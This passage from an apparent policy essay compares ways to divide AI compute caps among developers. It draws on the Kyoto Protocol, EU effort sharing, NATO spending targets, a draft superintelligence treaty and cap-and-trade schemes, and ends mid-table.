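Each of these formulas except the common ceiling needs a baseline year, and the choice of year can matter more than the choice of formula. Suppose company A used 45 units of compute in 2025 and 50 in 2026, while company B grew from 5 units to 50, and they agree on a combined cap of 80. If the baseline is 2026, the common ceiling, the same percentage and shares by past use all give each company 40 units. If the baseline is 2025, shares by past use give A 72 units and B only 8, a fifth of what B would get with the 2026 baseline.

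The example is extreme, but AI developers do grow at very different speeds, and states have argued over baselines when the differences were much smaller. The Kyoto Protocol (United Nations, 1997) set each industrialised country's limit for 2008 to 2012 at a percentage of its 1990 emissions, multiplied by five to cover the five years, but it made exceptions. Formerly communist countries could propose an earlier baseline year, and several chose one from before their heavy industry collapsed. Any country could use 1995 instead of 1990 for three groups of industrial gases, which raised its limit if it had emitted more of them in 1995. Countries whose forests and land use had been a net source of emissions in 1990 could add to their baseline the part of those emissions that came from changes in land use.

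Each of these exceptions raised someone's limit without changing the percentages that most people looked at. A compute pledge would invite similar requests. A company could ask for a different baseline year because a data centre opened late or it had rented half its chips to a customer. If members announce the baseline year in advance, a company can also run more experiments that year to raise its limit.

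### Europe's joint target under Kyoto

Article 4 of the protocol allowed a group of countries to meet their targets jointly. The fifteen states that then made up the European Union each had a target of 8 per cent below the base year. They pooled these into one 8 per cent cut, which they redivided among themselves in June 1998. The secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) published the result in *Agreement between the European Community and its Member States under Article 4* (2002). Eight states had to cut their emissions, by amounts ranging from 6 per cent in the Netherlands to 28 per cent in Luxembourg. France and Finland had to keep theirs level. Sweden could increase its emissions by 4 per cent, Ireland by 13, Spain by 15, Greece by 25 and Portugal by 27.

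No single formula produced these numbers. EUR-Lex's *UN climate negotiations*, an official summary of the decision, describes the targets as tailored to each country's relative wealth. That fits Portugal and Greece but not Sweden, which was rich and was still allowed to increase its emissions. The decision itself cites expected economic growth, energy mix and industrial structure. Sweden already got most of its electricity from nuclear and hydroelectric plants, so it had few cheap ways left to cut emissions.

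Germany and the United Kingdom took on most of the cuts, which is not obvious from the percentages. Based on the tonnes that the European Commission finally assigned, Germany's 21 per cent cut came to about 259 million tonnes a year and the United Kingdom's 12.5 per cent to about 97 million. All fifteen states together promised a net cut of roughly 345 million tonnes, less than those two promised alone. The increases allowed to the five other states also came to about 97 million tonnes, enough to offset the whole British cut.

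Germany could accept a 21 per cent cut partly because it was measured from 1990. East German industry collapsed after reunification that year, and by 1998 German emissions were already more than a tenth below their 1990 level. The same percentage cut from a 1995 baseline would have been much harder. This is a reason to doubt that Germany, the largest member, accepted its share purely out of generosity. It also suggests that a joint pledge is easier to divide when the biggest member has some cheap reductions available.

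The states agreed on percentages long before they agreed on tonnes. Some of them attached assumptions about their base-year emissions to the 1998 deal, and the 2002 decision gave the Commission until the end of 2006 to work out the amounts in tonnes. The Commission was still amending those amounts in December 2010, almost three years into the period they applied to. Emissions inventories change as statisticians improve their methods, and chip-hour totals would change too when auditors revised a conversion ratio between two types of chip.

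Article 4 also settled who would be responsible for a failure. If the fifteen states stayed within their combined total, the protocol treated all of them as having complied, including any state that had missed its national target. If they exceeded the total, each state was responsible only for the target it had notified to the UN. The European Community, which had joined the protocol in its own right, shared that responsibility. European law would have required each state to meet its own target in both cases.

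Nobody had to apply the failure clause, because the Union and its members met their commitments for 2008 to 2012. The financial crisis reduced emissions in the same years, so this success is only weak evidence that the division worked.

A host state could use the same structure for AI. The United States, for example, could accept a national total and divide it among its developers. Other states would then need to hold only the United States to account. If the developers together exceeded the total, American regulators would look for the company that had broken its own limit.

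The protocol also had a rule that existing commitments would not change if the Union admitted new states after 1997. A pledge among companies would need a similar rule for mergers, because a company that cannot buy another member's fixed share might still be able to get it by buying that member.

### Europe's targets for 2030

The European Union's current system, the Effort Sharing Regulation, covers emissions from domestic transport, buildings, agriculture, waste and small industry. Power stations and heavy industry are in a separate trading scheme. *Regulation (EU) 2018/842* (2018) was meant to distribute the effort according to relative GDP per head. It required a total cut of 30 per cent between 2005 and 2030, with national targets ranging from zero for Bulgaria to 40 per cent for Luxembourg and Sweden. *Regulation (EU) 2023/857* (2023) raised the total to 40 per cent. Bulgaria now has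 to cut by 10 per cent, and Denmark, Germany, Luxembourg, Finland and Sweden by 50 per cent.

Several countries' positions have changed a great deal since Kyoto:

| State | Kyoto target, 2008–2012 against base year | Effort Sharing target, 2030 against 2005 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Luxembourg | −28% | −50% |
| Germany | −21% | −50% |
| Sweden | +4% | −50% |
| Ireland | +13% | −42% |
| Spain | +15% | −37.7% |
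| Portugal | +27% | −28.7% |

The two columns cover different emissions, so they are better for comparing countries' ranks than their effort. Ireland moved from the group allowed to increase emissions to the group with the deepest cuts because it became rich, at least on paper (foreign companies book large profits there, which inflates its GDP). Shares based on income have to change as incomes change, and the Union revises the whole table about once a decade.

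The 2023 increase depended much less on income than the original targets did. The Union added between 10 and 12 percentage points to the required cuts of 23 of the 27 states. Sweden's permitted emissions fell by a sixth, from 60 to 50 per cent of their 2005 level, and Bulgaria's by a tenth, from 100 to 90. Malta's required cut stayed at 19 per cent. Its GDP per head justified a larger cut than it could make at a reasonable cost, and the Union also gave it more room to count cancelled permits from the trading scheme towards its target. An income formula measures a state's ability to pay but not the cost of cutting its emissions.

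The national limits also use a second baseline. The limit for 2030 depends on emissions in 2005, but the limits for the years before it follow a straight line that starts from a state's average emissions in 2021 to 2023. Suppose two states each emitted 100 units in 2005 and must reach 50 in 2030. One averaged 80 units in 2021 to 2023, and the other averaged 70. Over the five years from 2026 to 2030, the first state may emit 298 units and the second 282, so the first gets 16 more units because it had cut its emissions less. Most of those three baseline years had passed when the Union adopted the rule in April 2023, which left governments little time to exploit it.

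A state may transfer to other states up to 10 per cent of its allocation for each year from 2021 to 2025, and up to 15 per cent for each year from 2026 to 2030. The Union raised these transfer limits in 2023 because it was tightening the targets and wanted states to be able to meet them at a lower cost. A state that uses less than its allocation in a year may also sell the surplus or save part of it for later years. Until 2025, states could borrow up to 7.5 per cent of the following year's allocation.

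Compliance is fairly good overall but poor in some countries. The Brussels Times' *EU greenhouse gas emissions fell in 2025, but nine countries lagged behind* (2026) reports that the European Commission expects emissions in these sectors to be 38.5 per cent below their 2005 level by 2030. Emissions would then be 2.5 per cent above the permitted amount. They hardly fell in 2025. To reach the Union's overall climate target, these sectors would have to cut emissions as much in the next five years as in the previous two decades, according to the European Environment Agency's annual review, summarised in The Brussels Times' *EU emissions cuts stall despite nearing 2030 target, warns new report* (2026).

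The European Commission will ask nine EU states, including Germany, for corrective plans because they are not making enough progress on greenhouse gas emissions, according to Kısa Dalga's *Almanya dâhil 9 AB ülkesi için sera gazı uyarısı* (2026), a Turkish reprint of a Deutsche Welle report. Each state then has three months to explain why it is behind and propose further measures with a strict timetable. The Commission may give an opinion on the plan within four months, and a state that ignores the opinion must publicly justify itself. The penalties are harsher at the formal compliance checks in 2027 and 2032. A state that exceeded its limit carries the excess into the next year, multiplied by 1.08, and may not transfer allocations to others until it complies.

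States that are behind can buy surplus from states that are ahead, but this works badly when the largest member is behind. If the Union misses its total, the surpluses of the successful states cannot cover all the deficits, whatever the transfer limit is. A joint AI pledge would probably have the same weakness. A small developer that used less than its share could do little to make up for Google exceeding its own.

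The European Union has courts, a common budget and members that expect to negotiate with each other for decades. Yet with four years left before the deadline, nine of its 27 states are still not on track to meet their targets. AI companies share none of these institutions, so they would probably comply less well with a similar table of limits.

### NATO's spending targets

NATO asks every member to spend the same percentage of GDP on defence. This resembles a minimum share of compute for safety research more than a limit on capabilities, because members promise to contribute something rather than give something up. A flat percentage automatically accounts for size. It accounts for wealth only in that a richer country pays more in euros, while a poor country still contributes the same fraction of a smaller income per head.

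NATO defence ministers first agreed in 2006 to aim to spend 2 per cent of GDP on defence. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, heads of government promised that countries below this level would "aim to move towards" it within a decade. Three of the 28 members met the target that year, and fewer than ten did in 2021. In August 2025 NATO estimated that every member with armed forces would meet it that year. Reaching the target therefore took almost two decades, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and doubts about American protection probably explain more of the increase than the promise does.

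At their June 2025 summit in The Hague, the members agreed to raise the target to 5 per cent by 2035. At least 3.5 per cent must go to core defence, and up to 1.5 per cent can go to related purposes such as infrastructure, cyber security and industry. Each member submits annual plans, and the alliance will review progress in 2029.

Before the summit, Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, called 5 per cent unreasonable and argued that Spain could supply all the forces NATO had asked of it for about 2.1 per cent of GDP. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, confirmed in a letter that Spain could decide for itself how to supply those forces. Spain signed the final declaration, which said "Allies commit" where a draft had said "we commit". Rutte maintained that Spain would need to spend 3.5 per cent of GDP to supply the forces.

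Sánchez and the other NATO members disagreed about what the share should measure. He wanted NATO to judge Spain by the forces it provides, and they wanted to judge it by what it spends. An AI developer could likewise claim that its safety researchers achieve with 10 per cent of its compute what others achieve with 25. This claim is hard to refute because outsiders can check spending much more easily than results, so every member of the pledge has a reason to try it.

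President Trump threatened Spain with higher tariffs after the summit, and in October 2025 he suggested that NATO should perhaps expel it, though the North Atlantic Treaty has no procedure for doing so. By NATO's estimates for 2025, only Poland, Lithuania and Latvia already spent more than 3.5 per cent of GDP on core defence, while Spain had just reached 2 per cent.

In the summer of 2025, Italian ministers suggested that a planned €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily could count as a defence investment under the looser 1.5 per cent, because troops might need to cross it. The American ambassador to NATO warned against such creative accounting. AI companies could relabel capability research as safety work at least as easily, and a uniform percentage would favour the members that are best at this.

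### One ceiling for every AI developer

The most fully drafted AI agreement uses a common ceiling. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which holds that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. They want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades, so their limits are much stricter than those in the proposals for pacing.

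The draft sets three levels for a training run, whoever carries it out:

- Up to 10^22 operations, developers need no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, they must report the run in advance, hand over the code and data for review, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10^24 operations, training is illegal, apart from exceptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars.

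Further training of a finished model, called post-training, has a lower ceiling, 10^23. Any chip cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s must be in a declared, monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues use compute as a stand-in for capability, and they chose a limit of 10^24 operations because they expected models below that level to be safe with the methods of 2025. The limit was slightly below what developers near the frontier were using, to leave a margin for improvements in methods. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations. The lower limit for post-training is meant for the 50 to 100 existing models above 10^24. Anyone can already download many of these, so a treaty cannot stop people from using them, but it can try to stop large improvements.

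The chip limit follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed in a low-precision number format perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. Somebody with an undeclared cluster of this size would need a week to reach 10^22 operations, when a run must be reported, and two years to reach 10^24, when it becomes illegal. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely exceed the limit by accident. A lower limit would cover more clusters, but small ones are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100.

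These numbers are guesses, as the draft says, and other people have guessed very differently. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals whose first thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a factor of ten thousand. Most of these proposals impose duties such as audits above the threshold, rather than a ban. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, and a vetoed California bill used 10^26.

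Better training methods also let developers do more under a fixed compute ceiling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 operations in December 2026 would achieve about as much as a run of 4 × 10^24 did in August 2025. DeepSeek used roughly that larger amount for its reasoning model R1, so the safety margin would already be gone. The draft therefore bans research into better training methods and lets the head of its technical body lower the thresholds immediately, for thirty days. After that, the United States and China must both approve the change.

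A limit on single runs holds every member to the same maximum run size but does not restrict the number of runs, so a developer with a million chips could still train thousands of permitted models while a small one trained a few. At the frontier, though, the limit removes the advantage of size. The leaders would bear most of the loss, and the draft acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead. China would get an equal vote and the same limits while giving up much less compute, which makes the proposal more attractive to China than to the United States.

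### Small developers and size thresholds

Small developers complain that rules shaped by a few large companies will keep those companies dominant. Their complaints grew in August 2026, when the White House agreed on a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government a new model for review up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the government did not plan to publish the framework and that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it. Smaller and open-source developers worried that customers would prefer closed models with the government's approval.

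The framework apparently left out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some people told Nolan that this could help companies trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles. Others thought exclusion could hurt these companies more than inclusion, because their models could never get the approval that customers wanted. Both could be right, since a bank may insist on a reviewed model while a start-up may want the cheapest one that works.

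A size threshold addresses the part of the complaint about cost. If a duty begins at 100,000 chips, a developer with 20,000 does not need a compliance department. But the exempt developer also gets no seal of approval, and customers might even take the exemption as a sign that nobody has checked its models. A pledge could fix this by letting exempt developers volunteer for the same review, preferably with the large members paying for it. Even with a threshold, the large companies would still write the rules, and they would have a stake in where the threshold is set.

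The rule for dividing the cap probably matters more to a newcomer than the exemption does. Large companies have reason to favor shares based on past use, which give them most of the cap and latecomers nothing. A common ceiling is much better for a small developer, which can grow until it reaches the same limit as Google.

Even a common ceiling can protect established companies if it applies only to new models. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, companies that trained models above 10^24 operations before the treaty could keep running and selling them, while nobody else could train a competitor of the same size. Training runs above 10^22 operations could use only methods from an approved list, because a better method can undo the compute limit. This restriction would hurt small developers in particular, since new methods are one of the few ways they can beat large ones.

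There is also a safety argument against exemptions. The open-weight models that the White House framework left out include those of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the Chinese developers that most worry US officials. An exemption based on company size is reasonable only while small companies cannot build anything dangerous. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a threshold of 10^24 operations would have to drop to about 10^23 after two years to cover equally capable models. The lower threshold would apply to many of the developers the exemption was supposed to spare.

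## Tradable allowances

A fixed share can force one member to make a ruinous cut that another could have made for almost nothing. Tradable allowances let the first member pay the second to make the cut instead. An allowance is a permit to use one unit of whatever the pledge limits, and its holder may sell it. The number of allowances sets the total, and trading determines how much each member uses. Governments have used this system, called cap and trade, to limit air pollution since the 1980s, but nobody has tried it on compute.

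### The yearly cycle

Most schemes repeat the same six steps every year:

1. An authority sets the cap, say 80 units of capabilities compute, and creates 80 allowances.
2. It gives the allowances to members or sells them at auction.
3. Members trade, and a registry records who holds each allowance.
4. Each member measures its use, and an auditor checks the figure.
5. After the year ends, each member hands in one allowance for every unit it used, and the authority cancels them.
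6. A member that hands in too few pays a penalty.

An authority that gives allowances away can divide them by past use, as with fixed shares. The main alternative is to use a benchmark, where the authority multiplies a company's output by the allowances an efficient company would need per unit. According to *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026), existing carbon schemes set the benchmark at 90 per cent of the average company's efficiency, or at the level of the most efficient tenth of companies making a product. A steelmaker that is more efficient than the benchmark gets more allowances than it needs and can sell the surplus. If the authority auctions allowances instead, newcomers and established companies pay the same price, and the authority keeps the money.

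Measuring each developer's research is as hard as under fixed shares, and trading makes cheating more attractive. Under a fixed limit, a developer that hides ten units of research gets to do ten units more than its limit allows. If it can trade, it can also hide ten units that its allowances would have covered and sell those allowances for cash.

A developer that uses more compute than its allowances cover must make up the shortfall as well as pay a fine. In the European Union's carbon market, a company pays €100, adjusted for inflation, for each tonne it emits without an allowance, and still has to hand in the missing allowance the next year. If it only had to pay, a rich company could keep exceeding its limit, and total emissions would exceed the cap. AI developers that spend tens of billions of dollars on chips would probably do the same if the only penalty were a fine.

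Credit schemes resemble tradable allowances but don't limit total compute use. A company earns credits by staying below its baseline and has to buy them if it exceeds that baseline. A new company that stays below its baseline adds credits to the market, so total use can keep rising as the industry grows.

### When members stop trading

Suppose companies A and B each use 50 units of compute, and their joint total has to fall to 80. Each unit a company gives up costs it more than the last. After A has given up n units, giving up another costs it about n million dollars. B relies more on compute, so the same step costs it 3n million.

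If each company gets 40 allowances and can't trade, each gives up 10 units. The last unit costs A $10 million and B $30 million, so both gain if A sells B an allowance for any price in between. They keep trading until A has given up 15 units and B has given up 5. At that point the last unit costs each of them $15 million, and no price for another allowance would benefit both. If B buys all five allowances at that final price, the costs in millions of dollars are:

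| | A, no trade | B, no trade | A, with trade | B, with trade |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Units given up | 10 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Cost of giving them up | 50 | 150 | 112.5 | 37.5 |
| Paid for allowances | 0 | 0 | −75 | 75 |
| Net cost | 50 | 150 | 37.5 | 112.5 |

Trading cuts the total cost from $200 million to $150 million, and both companies save money.

The same reasoning works for any number of members. Let L(x) be a member's loss from using only x units, A the allowances it starts with, and p the market price. It chooses x to minimise

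L(x) + p × (x − A)

where the second term is negative if the member sells. The minimum is where −L′(x) = p, meaning that the loss from giving up one more unit equals the price. Since all members face the same price, the last unit given up costs all of them the same. The starting allowance A has dropped out of the condition. It changes how much a member pays or receives, but not how much compute it uses.

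W. David Montgomery (1972) proved a general version of this in *Markets in Licenses and Efficient Pollution Control Programs*. Under ideal conditions, a market in licences meets the limit at the lowest total cost, and how much each party finally uses does not depend on who received the licences first. If A starts with 50 allowances and B with 30, B buys 15 instead of 5 and pays $225 million instead of $75 million, but A still uses 35 units and B 45. Negotiators can therefore set the starting allowances to make the deal acceptable to everybody without raising the total cost of the cut.

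In theory, the starting division of allowances does not affect how much each member ends up using, but this holds only under demanding conditions. Members must take the price as given, comply with the rules and minimise their costs, and trading must cost nothing. *Distributing Pollution Rights in Cap-and-Trade Programs* (Fowlie and Perloff, 2013) tested the result on a smog programme in southern California and found no significant effect of a company's starting allowances on its emissions. But that programme had hundreds of facilities, while a market in frontier compute might have five or six serious buyers.

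The formula also requires that a member's loss depend only on its own use, a condition AI developers would probably violate. A steelmaker loses little when a rival emits an extra tonne, but an AI developer loses customers when a rival does more research, so it might buy allowances just to keep them from that rival.

Montgomery also dealt with pollution that does more harm in some places than in others. If factories trade simple emission permits one for one, total emissions stay the same, but the smoke can collect over one town. He proposed a separate licence for the pollution that reaches each monitored place. Compute has a similar problem, because a unit may be more dangerous at a developer with better research methods or worse safeguards. Trading can then increase risk without increasing total compute.

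### Saving allowances and limiting the price

Most schemes let members save unused allowances for later years. Companies save them when they expect the price to rise, which makes allowances more expensive now and cheaper later. Saving carbon allowances is fairly harmless, since a tonne does about the same damage whichever year it is emitted.

Saved compute allowances become more useful as research methods improve. If methods improve threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assumed in their draft treaty, a unit saved for two years would achieve as much as nine units do today. A developer could also save 10 units a year for four years and then use all 40 at once, perhaps just when its models are becoming dangerous. A pledge could make allowances expire, or cut saved allowances by two-thirds each year. But expiry would give companies a strong reason to use up spare allowances at the end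 of the year, whether or not they need the compute.

Borrowing allowances from future years is riskier still. The borrower might leave the pledge before it has paid them back.

An authority can also limit the price. It can refuse to sell allowances below a minimum price at auction, or promise to sell extra ones to anybody who pays a maximum price. California's carbon market does both. The maximum protects companies from unexpectedly high costs, but it lets them exceed the cap just when they most want to. In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman (1974) showed that a firm limit on quantity is better if harm rises steeply with each additional unit, and a fixed price is better if it rises gently. The choice for compute depends on whether risk jumps at some level of research or grows gradually, which nobody knows.

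### Europe's carbon market

The European Union's emissions trading system started in 2005 and now covers power stations, heavy industry, and some aviation and shipping. In its first three years, each government proposed how many allowances its own companies would get and had to give out at least 95 per cent of them free. No government wanted to handicap its own industry. In spring 2006, the first audited figures showed that companies had received about 4 per cent more allowances than they had needed in 2005. The price halved within days from about €30. Companies could not save these allowances for the next trading period, so by late 2007 the price had fallen to a few cents.

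Free allowances also made power companies richer. A company that burns coal uses up allowances it could have sold, so it adds their market price to its electricity price even if it got them for free. A compute scheme that gave away allowances based on past use would likewise give established developers a valuable asset.

In the second period, from 2008 to 2012, the EU allocated fewer allowances and let companies save unused ones. Then the financial crisis cut industrial output, and companies bought large numbers of cheap credits from projects abroad. By 2013 the surplus was about 2 billion allowances, more than a year's emissions, and the price had fallen below €5.

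The Union took about a decade to repair the market. In 2013 a single cap replaced the national ones, and power stations in most countries had to buy their allowances at auction. The Union held back 900 million allowances from the auctions of 2014 to 2016. Since 2019 it has automatically moved allowances into a reserve when too many are in circulation, and in 2023 it cancelled about 2.5 billion of them. The price briefly reached €100 in February 2023. A reform that year made the cap fall faster, so that emissions would be 62 per cent below their 2005 level by 2030.

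In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (February 2026), Christoph puts the fall in emissions covered by the EU's carbon market at roughly 47 per cent. The European Commission reported a similar fall between 2005 and 2023, and one of about 50 per cent by 2024. Trading did not cause all of this, because subsidies for wind and solar power and the recession after 2008 also reduced emissions. In *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices*, Bayer and Aklin (2020) estimated that the market itself cut emissions by about 1.2 billion tonnes from 2008 to 2016, or 3.8 per cent of what the Union would otherwise have emitted.

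These sectors have also done much better than transport, buildings and agriculture, where each state has a fixed national target. That comparison probably overstates the effect of trading, because replacing a coal plant is easier than replacing millions of cars and boilers. The market's early failure is probably more relevant to AI. Although the market had audits, a registry and courts, it achieved little while its members set their own caps too high.

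### Kyoto's trade between states

The Kyoto Protocol let industrialised countries trade parts of their national emissions limits for 2008 to 2012. Russia and Ukraine only had to keep their emissions at the 1990 level, and the collapse of Soviet industry had already pushed them far below it without any effort to cut emissions. Over the five years, Russia had more than 5 billion tonnes to spare and Ukraine about 2.5 billion. The fifteen states of the European Union had together promised to cut about 1.7 billion tonnes over the same period, so they could in principle have bought their entire cut several times over from Russia and Ukraine.

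The protocol had a rule against overselling. A seller had to keep at least 90 per cent of its allocation, or five times its latest yearly emissions if that was less. For Russia the second amount was much less, so it could sell nearly its whole surplus.

The trade was limited mostly by a lack of buyers. The United States, which people had expected to be the largest buyer, never ratified the protocol, and many European governments considered the surplus worthless for the climate. Japan bought allowances for 30 million tonnes from Ukraine in 2009 on the condition that Ukraine spend the money on cutting emissions, but the next Ukrainian government accused its predecessor of spending it on pensions.

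Russia and Ukraine also turned some of their spare units into credits for projects that supposedly reduced emissions, and European companies could use these credits in the carbon market. In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) judged most of the credits to be of doubtful quality and estimated that they may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes.

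Trading helped some countries comply. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) reports that nine of the 36 countries that took full part, including Japan and Spain, emitted more than their limits. All nine covered the difference with emission units from elsewhere.

A compute pledge could create the same kind of surplus if a developer with a large baseline dropped out of the frontier race. The developer was going to stop its research anyway, and selling its allowances would let rivals do research with compute that would have gone unused under fixed shares. An authority could cancel the allowances of a member that stops frontier research, but companies would then keep a small research team going to hold on to their allowances.

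### Montreal's production rights

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has allowed countries to transfer production rights from the start. Its limits for CFCs, the main group, began at the 1986 level and were to fall to half of it by the end of the 1990s. A country that had made less than 25,000 tonnes in 1986 could transfer production to or from another country, as long as the two stayed within their combined limit. Larger producers could exceed their limits by only 10 per cent of their 1986 output, later 15 per cent, for transfers and for supplying developing countries. In 1990 the members dropped these restrictions and let any country transfer any part of its production limit. Both governments must notify the protocol's secretariat of the transfer's terms and the period it covers.

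The transfers were meant for what the protocol calls industrial rationalisation. Without them, many factories would have run at a fraction of their capacity as the limits tightened. A producer could use a transfer to close a plant in one country and run one in another at full capacity.

The United States also let companies trade allowances with each other. By mid-1991, 34 companies had made 80 trades. Later rules deducted an extra 1 per cent of the amount sold from the seller's allowance, so every trade slightly reduced the total. Congress taxed the chemicals from 1990, at first at $1.37 a pound for the most common CFCs. The tax recovered some of the profit that companies made from scarcity.

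Two features of the Montreal Protocol would be useful in an AI pledge. The protocol counts consumption (production plus imports minus exports) separately from production, so a country that sells its production rights can still import the chemicals. A compute pledge could similarly let a state give up training runs but keep using other countries' models. The protocol also weights each chemical by the harm it does. A tonne of halon 1301, used in fire extinguishers, counts as ten tonnes of CFC-11. Countries can trade only within a group of similar chemicals, and CFCs and halons are in different groups.

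Countries have since phased out about 99 per cent of these chemicals. Trading contributed only a little to this, because chemical companies found substitutes fairly quickly and the limits soon fell to zero. AI developers have no comparable substitute for compute.

### Permits weighted by risk

Christoph proposes a similar weighting for AI. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, using compute thresholds and related signs of capability, and cap the total compute for those runs. Developers would need permits for them. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and their findings would determine a multiplier:

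permits needed = compute used × risk multiplier

Christoph gives no values for the multiplier. If it were 0.5 for a careful developer and 1.5 for a careless one, a 30-unit run would require 15 permits from the careful developer and 45 from the careless one. At market price p, a developer with multiplier m pays m × p for each unit of compute. Trade would equalise the loss per permit across developers, and the careful developer would end up with more compute than under a plain cap.

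Unlike fixed shares, the multiplier gives developers a financial incentive to improve their safeguards. This incentive is strongest for the largest developers. Reducing the multiplier from 1.5 to 1 frees 15 permits for a developer that uses 30 units of compute, but only 1.5 for one that uses 3. The evaluation may cost both about the same.

Under a cap on weighted compute, total compute can still rise as safeguards improve. With 80 permits, developers can use 80 units if all their multipliers are 1, and 160 units if all are 0.5. The regulator could issue fewer permits as safeguards improve, but then the companies would lose part of their reward. The bigger difficulty is that somebody has to judge the safeguards. Christoph wants to regulate compute to avoid subjective judgements about models, but setting the multipliers requires such judgements, and a company could save a great deal of money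 by influencing them.

Christoph compares the multiplier to risk weights in banking, where regulators have had this problem. Large banks could calculate many of their own weights, and supervisors found that different banks gave similar assets very different weights. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, agreed that a bank's own calculations may not bring its risk-weighted total below 72.5 per cent of the figure from the standard method. A compute scheme would probably need a similar floor.

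Random audits and escalating penalties would enforce the permits. Christoph admits that carbon markets took years to calibrate, and that developers might split a large run into smaller runs below the threshold.

### Permits for serving customers

Bornstein and Bedi want to reduce AI's electricity use and help small companies compete, so they leave training out. They fear that a cap on all compute would be harsh and would damage research. Their permits, which they call AI Allowances, cover only inference for customers and apply only to companies above a certain size. A company gets

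allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

where output is the number of operations it performs, and the benchmark is the power allowed per operation. The assistance factor is normally 1, and the authority can raise or lower it for individual companies, for instance to punish monopolistic behaviour.

Suppose two companies each perform 100 operations and the benchmark is 1 unit of power per operation. Both get 100 allowances. If one needs 0.8 units per operation, it uses 80 allowances and can sell 20. The other needs 1.25 units per operation, so it uses 125 allowances and has to buy 25. Bornstein and Bedi expect some small companies to earn part of their income from such sales, although this requires them to be more efficient than Google or OpenAI, which already have strong commercial reasons to save power.

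Their formal result says that a company uses less compute under this scheme than without it. They assume that a company's loss from poor performance is 1/x^k, where x is its compute and k measures how quickly performance improves. Each unit of compute costs a, and an allowance for one unit costs b. The company's best choice is then

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) without the scheme, and

x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)) with it.

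Neither formula includes the number of free allowances, so that number does not affect how much compute the company uses, which is Montgomery's result. With k = 1, a = 1 and b = 3, the company cuts its use from 1 unit to 0.5. It sells 0.2 units of allowances if it starts with 0.7 and buys 0.2 if it starts with 0.3.

The proof takes a price above zero as given, but in a real market the price depends on the cap. If the authority gave many companies like this one allowances for 1 unit each, none would need to buy more, the price would fall to zero, and they would all keep using 1 unit. The price of European carbon allowances collapsed in 2007 for this reason. To keep the price at 3, the authority would have to issue each company allowances for only 0.5 units on average.

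Bornstein and Bedi also show that a company can end up better off under the scheme if it gets enough free allowances. In this example it needs more than two-thirds of a unit. The average allocation has to be half a unit, though, so some companies can gain only if others get less than they need.

The benchmark can also encourage companies to expand, because allowances depend on how much a company computes and more use this year can bring more allowances later. The proof leaves out this incentive because it covers a single year and treats the allowances as fixed. The scheme could make each operation use less power while the number of operations keeps growing.

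The scheme would also work against a pledge to slow the frontier, because it would raise the cost of serving customers but not of training. A developer might then move chips from customers to research, the opposite of what Dean and Larsen want. This isn't a fault in a scheme meant to save electricity, but developers would have to change what the allowances cover before using it in a pledge.

### Permits to build chips and robots

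The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. The group does not expect governments to follow it. The plan would cap how many chips and robots countries may build. Permits to build them "are sold to the highest bidder and can be freely traded", as quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026). Industry that relies on AI would operate only in special economic zones that all sides can monitor.

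A permit to build a chip is easier to enforce than an allowance to use one for an hour, because inspectors can count chips as they leave a small number of factories and don't need to know what each chip computes. The same permit covers chips used for research and chips used for customer service, so the plan limits capabilities through separate rules.

The review *Plan A by AI 2040* reports that the cap lets production of chips and robots quadruple every year. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion Nvidia H100 chips. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, give a limit of one doubling a year, but they may mean growth of the whole economy, which would be slower than growth in chips and robots. Even with the cap rising this fast, companies want so much more than it allows that a permit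 for one robot costs about $200,000. The reviewer expected an even higher price.

The government pays the auction revenue to all citizens as a dividend, since few of them still have paid work by the mid-2030s. The reviewer gives $45,000 a person in 2032. Selling 80 million robot permits at $200,000 each in one year would raise $16 trillion, enough to pay that to about 350 million Americans. The government would sell fewer permits that year if 80 million is the total number of robots and owners keep their permits. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's text, has the dividend starting at $25,000 in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. These figures depend on the plan's forecast of extreme growth, so they are not much use for estimating what an auction would raise in 2027.

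Growiec and colleagues consider the permits equivalent to a tax on chips and robots combined with a basic income. Companies would still own the machines, but everyone would get part of the proceeds. Growiec and colleagues think the permits would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because companies would have to pay before building anything.

### Who sets the cap and where permits can be used

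| | Christoph | Bornstein and Bedi | Plan A |
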